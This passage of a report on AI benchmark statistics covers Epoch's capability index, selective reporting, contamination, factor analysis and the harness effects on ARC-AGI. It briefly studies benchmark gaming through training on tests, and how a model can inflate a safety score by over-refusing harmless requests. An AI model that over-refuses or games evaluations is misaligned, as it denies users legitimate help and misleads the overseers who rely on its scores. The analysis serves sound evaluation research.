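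Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are. In late 2025, they estimated that the hardest ones were well beyond the best models. FrontierMath Tier 4 was among the difficult benchmarks they ranked, and GPT-6 Astra nearly solved it less than a year later. This is consistent with an overestimate, but faster progress than expected would also explain it.

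If the estimated difficulty of a new test is too high, the scores predicted for better models will be too low. A weakness in one of those models could then look like an ordinary result on a very hard test, and forecasts of when AI will solve the test will be too late. Residuals on new tests are therefore less reliable than residuals on tests where some models score in the middle of the range.

Perfect scores cause trouble at the other end, because 100% has infinite log-odds. Epoch counts any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, which has log-odds of 6.9. A cap of 99% would give log-odds of 4.6. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, that difference equals 11 index points, although other scores and the noise in the model would reduce the effect on the final estimate. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice does affect the current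 index. A solved test still informs the estimate, but how much it adds for the best models depends partly on an arbitrary cut-off.

### Missing scores

A full table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks would hold 6,802 scores, so about four fifths of them are missing. Whether that biases the fit depends on why they are missing.

Nobody needs to run a language model from 2019 on FrontierMath, because its other scores make it obvious that it would get about zero. The missing score is harmless because those other scores are already in the data. Epoch AI says it prioritizes testing frontier models and covers smaller ones less completely. This makes the estimates for small models less certain but does not bias them, as long as the choice of what to run depends only on results that are also in the data.

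Missing scores do bias the fit when a score's value affects whether it is published. Suppose a developer runs a model on eight benchmarks, where its scores differ from the predictions only by chance, and publishes the four that are highest relative to the predictions. Given Zhu's figure for the usual scatter, the published scores will be too high by about 0.33 in log-odds on average. That would raise the model's index value by 1.5 to 4 points, depending on the benchmarks' slopes. The four unpublished scores are also the ones most useful to a reader looking for weaknesses.

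If many developers report a benchmark only when their model did well on it, the benchmark will look easier than it is, and predictions of other models' scores on it will be too high. When an independent evaluator publishes every result, models will fall short of those predictions.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick flattering results. To counter this, it adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which appear "regardless of outcome". This reduces the bias but can't remove it. In Zhu's data, which come from Epoch's collection, developers supplied 26% of all scores. Their share was 40% on the ten anchor benchmarks, the older tests that connect early models with recent ones, compared with 19% on the rest. Selective reporting could therefore distort the scale most through the anchor benchmarks, where the scale depends most on each score.

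### Have developers optimised for the tests?

Ho and colleagues also checked whether models look better on the tests that developers care about. They counted a benchmark as "optimised-for" if at least one leading developer had publicly reported a score on it. From benchmarks released since 2024, they took nine that were optimised-for and ten that were not, and estimated every model's capability separately from each set.

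Capability was only 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that had been optimised for, equivalent to between two and three months of progress. To test whether this difference could be due to chance, the team repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and measured the difference each time. Random splits often produced differences as large, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37 depending on which benchmark was used to fix the scale.

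This makes it unlikely that the leading models' apparent progress comes mostly from training for publicised tests. If it did, they should look much weaker on the other ten. But the check was too small to rule out a modest effect. Judging by the p-values, the difference would have needed to be at least roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be statistically significant.

It also could not detect some forms of optimisation at any size. If every model gains equally from practice on a benchmark, the fit gives the benchmark a lower difficulty and leaves the models' estimated capabilities unchanged. If developers train on tasks that resemble both sets, scores rise on both. An average over all models can also hide large gains by a few. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of models with downloadable weights optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other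 developers do.

Restricting the check to recent benchmarks made the two sets similar in difficulty, but it excluded older benchmarks, whose questions have had the most time to leak into training data. Zhu examined those older benchmarks and found that, of the nine anchor benchmarks a registered test could cover, six behaved differently for newer models than for older models of the same estimated ability, which is consistent with contamination.

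Removing the six suspect tests hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it changed the distances between them. Zhu needed those distances to estimate how fast the price of AI falls when quality is held constant. The estimated fall, measured in log price per year, ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 across methods. Removing the suspect tests lowered the estimate by 0.40 under one of the three methods and by 0.51 under another. A problem with the tests can therefore badly distort estimates of how much better one model is than another, even if it barely affects their ranking.

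### Are the units arbitrary?

Some critics think such distances have no real meaning even when the data are clean. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the index to IQ and objects that equal steps on it need not be equal steps in capability. Everyone accepts that the zero point and unit size are conventions, as they are for degrees Celsius. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that this is true only because Epoch assumed a logistic curve.

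A little algebra shows the problem. Define a new capability $C'=e^{C}$ and a new difficulty $D'=e^{D}$. The formula becomes

$$\text{score}=\frac{(C')^{\alpha}}{(C')^{\alpha}+(D')^{\alpha}},$$

which predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. On the old scale, the best models gain a steady 0.55 units a year. On the new one, capability multiplies by 1.7 every year, which is exponential growth. No benchmark score can show which description is right.

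The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the S-curve. Lewis considers this fairly minor, since a different curve would mostly change the fine detail. The larger worry is that the method assumes the curves for all benchmarks have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the scores would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

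The choice of benchmarks may also affect estimates of how fast AI is progressing. In the data of Ho and colleagues, the annual gain roughly doubled in 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. Epoch AI later found an acceleration in several measures at about the time the first reasoning models came out. Lewis points out that researchers also released many new benchmarks then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If those benchmarks favour what the new models do best, they could account for part of the acceleration, though Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. However, the method that Ho and colleagues used to detect the acceleration also found one in 38% of simulations that had none.

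The objection matters much less for residuals. Relabelling the units doesn't change a predicted score of 85%, so a model that scores 30% still falls 55 points short. But the prediction depends on a curve that is roughly right for that benchmark. Researchers can check the curve directly against the data where many models have scored in the middle range. If every model still scores near the bottom, the prediction for a stronger model is an extrapolation, and a different curve might give a very different prediction.

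## Can a combined score hide a real gap?

A single ability estimate can hide a real weakness even if the curve for every benchmark is right. The one-dimensional formula gives each model one capability value and treats everything else in its scores as noise. If a model cannot plan, the formula treats its poor results on planning tests as random error.

Suppose a model takes 40 benchmarks, each with a slope of 1, and scores as expected on 35 of them. The other five require planning, and on those its log-odds are 2.58 too low, which is the difference between scoring 85% and 30%, for example. Fitting a single ability to all 40 results averages the shortfall across them, so the estimate drops by $5\times2.58/40$, or about 0.32 units. The model then ranks below a second model that performs 0.2 units below the first model's expected level on every benchmark, even though the first model does better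 on 35 of the 40.

The gap is still visible in the residuals, which are about −2.26 on the planning tests and +0.32 on the rest. An evaluator can therefore keep the combined score and look for patterns in the residuals.

### Partial pooling within a domain

Benchmark results have several levels. Questions belong to benchmarks, benchmarks belong to domains such as coding or planning, and each AI model has some ability in each domain. A hierarchical (or multilevel) model estimates all these levels together. It allows an AI model to be weaker in one domain than in others, but uses partial pooling to limit the effect of one odd result.

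How much it pools depends on two standard deviations. The between-domain SD, $\tau$, is how far a model's real ability in a domain typically lies from its general ability. The noise SD, $\sigma$, is how far the result on one benchmark typically lies from the model's real ability in that domain, because of luck, a faulty answer key or an unsuitable harness. If $\bar r$ is the average residual on $n$ benchmarks in a domain, and their noise is independent, the estimated gap is

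$$\hat\delta=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}\,\bar r.$$

With the invented values $\tau=0.5$ and $\sigma=1.0$, a residual of −2.58 on one benchmark gives an estimated gap of only −0.52, because the fraction is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. If five benchmarks all have a residual of −2.58, the fraction rises to 0.56 and the estimate to −1.43. If a model's general ability predicts a score of 85% on another planning test of the same difficulty, the estimated gap lowers the expected score to 77% with one benchmark and 57% with five. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −1.39 to 0.36 with one benchmark, so there may be no gap, and from −2.09 to −0.78 with five.

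Adding questions to the one benchmark would hardly help. On a 100-question test with a score of 30%, the random choice of questions accounts for only about 5% of the assumed noise variance. Even unlimited questions would move the estimate only from −0.52 to −0.54, because the benchmark's peculiarities would remain.

Five benchmarks also provide less evidence if they share a source of error. If half the noise variance comes from something common to all five, such as the harness, the estimate shrinks from −1.43 to −0.76.

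### How much do abilities differ between domains?

The answer depends heavily on the value of $\tau$. This table keeps the noise SD at 1.0 and the average residual at −2.58:

| Between-domain SD | Estimated gap, one benchmark | Estimated gap, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | −0.52 | −1.43 |
| 1.0 | −1.29 | −2.15 |
| 2.0 | −2.06 | −2.46 |

Someone who assumes that abilities barely differ between domains will dismiss even five bad results, while someone who assumes large differences will accept one result almost at face value. Evaluators can instead estimate $\tau$ from data. Suppose they have five benchmarks in each of many domains, and residuals within a domain have an SD of 1.0. Chance alone would give the domain averages a variance of 1/5, or 0.2. If the observed variance is 0.45, the remaining 0.25 reflects real differences between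 domains, so $\tau$, their SD, is 0.5.

With only two or three domains, this calculation is too noisy to be much use, and the result depends mostly on the prior, the range of values the evaluator considered plausible beforehand. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that stating a prior openly at least lets other researchers criticise it. It also recommends checking, before looking at the data, what scores the prior implies.

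In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Under the prior, the standard deviation between domains was almost certainly below 0.2 in log-odds. The estimated accuracies were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, about 1.8 apart in log-odds, so the large number of questions had overridden the prior. With ten questions per domain, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates most of the way together. The hierarchical method put overall performance midway between the two domains, whereas a plain average over all the questions would have been about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning.

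The coding tests may have been harder, so this example does not show that the model was weak at coding. A search for gaps should use residuals instead. Each domain also contained only two benchmarks, and the example left out the benchmark level, so the narrow interval for coding (44% to 49%) applies to those two tests, not to coding in general.

The formula for $\hat\delta$ assumes that real gaps follow a bell curve. With $\tau=0.5$, a true gap of −2.58 would be more than five standard deviations from the mean, so the method practically rules out a missing capacity in advance. A fairer assumption might be that 95% of domains follow that curve and 5% follow a much wider one with an SD of 3. One benchmark then gives an estimate of −0.81 and a 16% chance that the domain belongs to the wider group, while five benchmarks that agree give −2.45 and a 93% chance. A single bad result is still weak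 evidence, but the method no longer shrinks a well-supported gap by nearly half.

Pooling usually makes estimates more accurate overall. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) found in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* that analysing two programs' results on many datasets jointly gave smaller errors than analysing each dataset separately. But pooling may not improve the estimate for the unusual domain that a critic cares about.

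### How many abilities do benchmarks measure?

If all benchmarks measured the same ability, there would be no domain gaps to find. Researchers test whether they do with factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying abilities, called factors, that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together.

A single factor often explains much of the variation in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the correlation was nearly as high across categories (0.68) as within them (0.79).

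These figures depend on which models researchers compare. Suppose a model's ability in each of two domains is the sum of a common part, which rises with each generation, and a separate part with an SD of 1. Across many generations, the common part might have an SD of 3, giving the two abilities a correlation of 0.9. Among models released in the same few months, the common part might have an SD of only 0.5, and the correlation would be 0.2. The correlation is lower only because the range of models is narrower. Epoch AI warns of this problem in its own correlations, because some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025 and others cover only a single year.

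In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the main factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The drop could mean models are becoming more specialised. The evidence is very weak, though, because the first group had eight models and the second had four.

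Model size also explains part of what benchmark scores have in common. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in ordinary factor analysis is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. When he modeled size as influencing several separate abilities, that factor disappeared, and the new estimates predicted scores on unseen tests better than those from an earlier method based on size and performance trends.

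Researchers disagree about the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found one, and attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests.

One model can have a serious gap even when a single factor is very dominant across models. If 100 models took ten benchmarks and their scores had an SD of 2 in log-odds, a single residual of −2.58 would account for less than 0.2% of the total variation. We can therefore infer almost nothing about whether a particular model can plan from the fact that one factor explains 75% of the differences between models.

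### A general ability plus specific ones

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. They preferred one with a general factor $g$ and a separate factor $s_k$ for each benchmark $k$. A model's chance of answering a question on that benchmark correctly is then

$$\Pr(\text{correct})=\sigma(a_g\,g+a_k\,s_k-b),$$

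where $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_g$ and $a_k$ set how much each ability matters. Two models can get the same score on a benchmark although one has high general ability and a weak specific skill, and the other has the reverse.

The general factor rose reliably with model size. The specific factor for following instructions did not, but it was much higher in models tuned to follow instructions. Those models also tended to have a lower specific factor on MuSR, a reasoning test, though this difference was less reliable. In a combined score, the two differences would partly cancel out.

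When the team ranked models by general ability instead of leaderboard score, about 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. A single score is thus good enough for sorting models into broad groups and much less trustworthy for picking the best one. (The 4,000 entries also contain less information than the number suggests, because many are variants of the same few base models.)

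In the study, some of the more flexible structures still fitted well after the team assigned questions to benchmarks at random. A benchmark's name is therefore an imperfect guide to which skills its questions share, and a hierarchical model that groups benchmarks into domains by name may pool the wrong ones.

Safety benchmarks more clearly need more than one score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight of them, which cover refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and telling the truth. Among 134 models with complete results, one factor explained 47% of the variation in ability, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The paper names the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but acknowledges that the data do not clearly show whether two or three factors fit better.

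Averaging the eight benchmarks would hide a trade-off. Models that scored well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a test of answering requests that only look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind, because more of the benchmarks reward refusal than penalize it. These tests measure behavior more than capability, so capability benchmarks may not show the same trade-off.

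Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also show that a model's pattern of answers can reveal a local change that its total score hides. They used a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a model's answers are given its overall ability, as when it fails easy questions but passes hard ones. They told models to be extremely cautious only in the category of harmful requests where the models had been weakest. The statistic flagged 90% of these runs, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of normal models. It flagged only 35% when the instruction applied to every question, because an even change makes a model look much like an ordinary one with a different overall ability.

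### Gaps that belong to one developer's models

Some residuals form a pattern by developer. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic had put more effort into code and Google into images.

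Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reached a similar result with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The main component captured about half the variation and gave every listed benchmark a positive weight. The next component gave high weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. This component was only borderline significant, and the two analyses used essentially the same data, so neither independently confirms the other.

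A gap like this can be real for several generations of one company's models without being evidence about language models in general. If Claude models do badly on an image test and Gemini models do well, the obvious explanation is that the two companies chose to train their models for different things.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one factor dominates. A single underlying ability may help with every task, so a developer who improves it improves the model at everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Scores would look almost the same either way. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's work on coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the abilities are separate, a model could be far worse at something no developer has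 worked on than readers would expect from its combined score.

### A gap that every model shares

Factor analysis cannot find such a gap if all the models have it. It relies on correlations, which measure whether models that do better on one test also do better on another, and there are no differences to correlate when every model gets the same score. Krakauer notes that saturated benchmarks become useless for factor analysis for this reason, and the same is true of a benchmark on which every model scores zero. Researchers normally remove questions on which all the models behave alike before this kind of analysis, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did.

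Human hearing works the same way. If a hearing test included tones at 40 kHz, which cats can hear, every person would fail them. An analysis of the results might find separate factors for quiet sounds and high notes, but not one for ultrasound, because everyone would have the same score on those tones.

Putting benchmarks on one scale can still hide a gap that all the models share. Suppose every model lacks a capacity that one benchmark requires, and this lowers all their log-odds on it by 2.58. If the slope is 1, the fit raises the benchmark's difficulty by 2.58, which leaves every residual at zero and makes the benchmark look like an ordinary hard test. Five such benchmarks would look like five hard tests, so the partial pooling described above would estimate no gap in any model.

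Existing models differ mainly along one or two dimensions, but that is not evidence that they have every important ability or that they lack one. A test can be hard for every model without requiring an ability they lack. To find out whether a test requires a missing ability, researchers need to compare the models with something that might have it, usually people. They can also give a model a new component, such as a memory store, and check whether its scores rise on the tests suspected of requiring the ability but not on equally hard ones.

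### Averages, minimums and profiles

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose the comparison with people. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure it, they adapted tests from human psychology in ten domains, each worth 10 points:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
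| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total is effectively an average of the ten domain scores. It supports the claim that GPT-5 is much better overall than GPT-4 on this mix of skills, but it can't show whether a particular skill is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a model with 90 points could still be unable to store any new memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let a skill such as speed make up for the absence of memory. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would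 fall from 57 to 44.

The minimum is zero for both models. It is the right summary for a claim that requires every ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this argument about parity with an educated adult, which a model with such an uneven profile does not reach, however high its total. But the minimum does not reflect any of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It also depends on a single result, so one faulty test can determine it, and it tends to fall as evaluators add domains.

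A geometric mean is a compromise that gives low scores more influence without ignoring the rest. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies it to the same data. GPT-5 scored 100%, 0%, 25% and 50% on four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of those scores is 43.8%, and the reported geometric mean is 1.9%. Strictly, a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. The 1.9% matches a calculation that replaces the zero with 0.0001%, and replacing it with 0.01% would have given about 6%. A summary that depends this heavily on an arbitrary choice isn't a good measure of how large a gap is.

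A claim about a specific gap needs the profile, the full list of domain scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting alongside the total. Here the profile supports the claim that GPT-4 and GPT-5, as tested, could not retain new information over the long term, but it doesn't show that language models in general can't. Developers already worked around the problem with long inputs and external search, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as substitutes that mask the weakness. But someone who cares only whether the whole system remembers last week's instructions might reasonably count an external store as memory.

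A profile is also less precise than a total because each entry rests on less data. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) estimated three separate abilities for 5,055 models from their answers to 858 questions. The five models with the highest estimates on each ability all had rank intervals that included first place, and many of those intervals spanned dozens or even hundreds of places. A low entry in a profile can therefore support a claim that a model lacks an ability only if the entry has its own interval and draws on several different benchmarks.

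## What did the ARC-AGI tests get right and wrong?

Some well-known claims about the limits of AI have rested on a single family of tests, the ARC-AGI puzzles. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced them in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. Language models did very badly on them for almost five years, and Chollet took this as evidence that the models could apply what they had memorised but not adapt to anything new. ARC Prize, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2024, now runs the tests and has released two harder versions.

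### The puzzles and the games

A puzzle in version 1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example "fill every closed shape with yellow". The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers should not help. Version 2, released in March 2025, has the same format but uses rules with several steps. People take about 30 seconds on average for a version 1 puzzle and about five minutes for a version 2 puzzle.

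Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 simple video games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes each game as a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells that changes when the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, called the semi-private set, and uses the other 55 for its yearly contest.

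A model's score depends on how many actions it takes as well as on whether it finishes. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model finishes in $a$ actions, the level score is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the human testers who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for that level, and ARC Prize stops a model that reaches five times the baseline. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that finishes only the first three of the five levels therefore scores 10% if it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each, and 40% if it matches the baseline.

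ARC Prize's report that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games follows from how it selected them. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

### Why each new version starts with low scores

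The stated aim of the series is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence. ARC Prize describes this gap as a moving target by definition, so when models solve one version, ARC Prize designs another that they fail. Its testing policy is to release a new version roughly every year, partly for security, because testing a commercial model means sending the private tasks to its developer's servers, and some may leak.

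This is a sensible way to direct research toward unsolved problems, but it also means that the newest version starts with low scores however capable models have become, as happened with FrontierMath. For version 3, the selection happened when ARC Prize looked for a kind of task that people could do and models could not. The published rules for keeping individual games involve human testers and random play, and include no step that removes games a language model can solve, so version 3 is not adversarially filtered in the strict sense.

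In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. By that standard, the score on the newest test is less informative than how hard such tests are to create and how long AI takes to saturate them.

### How long did each version last?

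GPT-3 scored 0% on version 1 in 2020, and GPT-4o had reached only 5% by 2024. Some much simpler programs did better. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in the 2024 contest scored 53.5% by continuing to train a model during the test. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% at a cost of about $26 per puzzle. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%.

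Version 2 remained unsaturated for a little over a year. The 2025 contest ended in November with a top score of 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and nobody won the grand prize for reaching 85%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams had passed 85% when ARC Prize announced its 2026 contest results on 4 December, with a top score of 91.25%. The winning programs can run offline, so they do not depend on a commercial model.

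Scores rose fastest on version 3. The table shows results on its semi-private games in the two harnesses ARC Prize now uses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter lets a model use its developer's own methods for retaining information during a long task.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
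| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal. ARC Prize's list doesn't specify the harness for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was probably the adapter. In the separate contest for version 3, the best entry scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

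Version 1 lasted about five years, version 2 at most 15 months, and version 3 less than six months with the adapter, though models have yet to solve version 3 in the standard harness. These shrinking lifetimes are probably better evidence of the pace of progress than the launch scores are. But they are only three data points, and interest in the tests also grew, from 913 teams in the 2020 contest to 8,466 across the two contests in 2026.

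### Did models learn to solve puzzles or to solve ARC puzzles?

ARC Prize believes that versions 1 and 2 ended up in developers' training data, intentionally or not. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model receives each puzzle as a grid of numbers, and the test prompt didn't mention the benchmark or the colours that ARC Prize's software uses to display the numbers. Yet in its reasoning the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

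The private puzzles were supposed to prevent memorisation, but they closely resembled the public ones. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the model has practised something close to almost any puzzle in the private set and hardly needs to adapt during the test.

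The colours show that Gemini had learned about ARC puzzles, which is unsurprising when hundreds of them are public, but not how much of its score depended on that knowledge. Rewriting private puzzles in an unfamiliar notation and measuring how far scores fall would test this directly. The same uncertainty applies to o3, because OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training puzzles. At the time, ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

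Other results also suggest that a system can score well on these puzzles without much general ability. Faisal mentions a network, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on version 2's public leaderboard with 76 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model has. On version 1, the search program from 2020 beat GPT-4o, though few people would say the program was better at adapting to new situations in general. This weakens low scores as evidence as well as high ones. If a simple search program can beat a language model on these puzzles, we may learn little about the model's adaptability from its low score.

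For version 3, ARC Prize deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones and published far fewer games. That makes it harder to explain GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score by memorisation. A developer could still train a model on many invented games of the same general kind, a risk that the *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges.

The new format also revealed large differences between models that had looked similar. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on version 1 and 81.7% on version 2 but only 2.55% on version 3. The gap could be due to practice on ARC-style puzzles or to a weakness at exploring and remembering, which the older puzzles hardly test.

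### How the harness lowered scores on version 3

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records to explain why these models scored below 1%. It attributed the scores to three weaknesses. The models noticed what an action did but did not infer a general rule from it, they mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and they finished levels without learning what they needed for the next. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth action that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never connected the two findings.

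In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% partly because the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 frames. One level in a public game takes people about 50 actions. The harness could therefore delete the first frames of a level before the model finished it.

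OpenAI then ran the model with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning between turns, and the other, called compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. The 38.3% can't be compared with the official 7.8%, which comes from the semi-private games. ARC Prize's launch paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but its current testing policy describes them as harder.

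These results suggest that the harness caused a large part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, but probably not all of it, because even with the better settings the model scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. The results also cast doubt on part of ARC Prize's diagnosis from May. A model that finishes a level and learns nothing from it may be bad at learning, or it may have lost access to the reasoning it used to finish the level. Lost reasoning is a less likely explanation for mistaking a game for Tetris. Replaying the same games with GPT-5.5's reasoning preserved would help distinguish between the two explanations.

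More elaborate harnesses raised scores much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way, though the figure is somewhat inflated because the team replayed games with scores below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached that score in a general-purpose harness with basic file and command-line tools. This result is not exactly comparable to the official 30.2%, because it presumably also comes from the public games, as ARC Prize restricts access to the others.

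### Should every model use the same harness?

ARC Prize had good reasons for keeping its harness simple. A harness can contain so much human problem-solving that the score no longer measures the model. To show this, ARC Prize published one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also wanted to compare models from different companies under identical conditions, and it argued that a truly general system wouldn't need special software for each new task.

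ARC Prize concluded that the gains from harnesses developed using public games do not carry over to unseen games. Its main evidence came from researchers at Duke University, who built a harness while working with three public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another game, TR87. In a game called BP35, the score was 0% with or without the harness. But TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the result suggests that gains sometimes do carry over.

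The argument about human help is also weaker when the model builds the harness itself. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models write a complete harness for version 3, play five games with it and revise the code twice. Across 27 attempts, scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Some models can evidently write much of the missing software, although their revisions did not reliably carry over to new games or preserve what already worked.

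A minimal harness may not be neutral. Human testers remember their thoughts from one move to the next, while a model in the standard harness must write down anything it will need later. People who count good note-taking as part of intelligence will consider this fair, but those interested in whether a model can learn a game's rules may think the extra demand hides its competence.

In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that this could make comparisons between companies less equal, but thought that acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize has reported results from both harnesses since September.

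Its results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice matters. The table lists scores on the semi-private games by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

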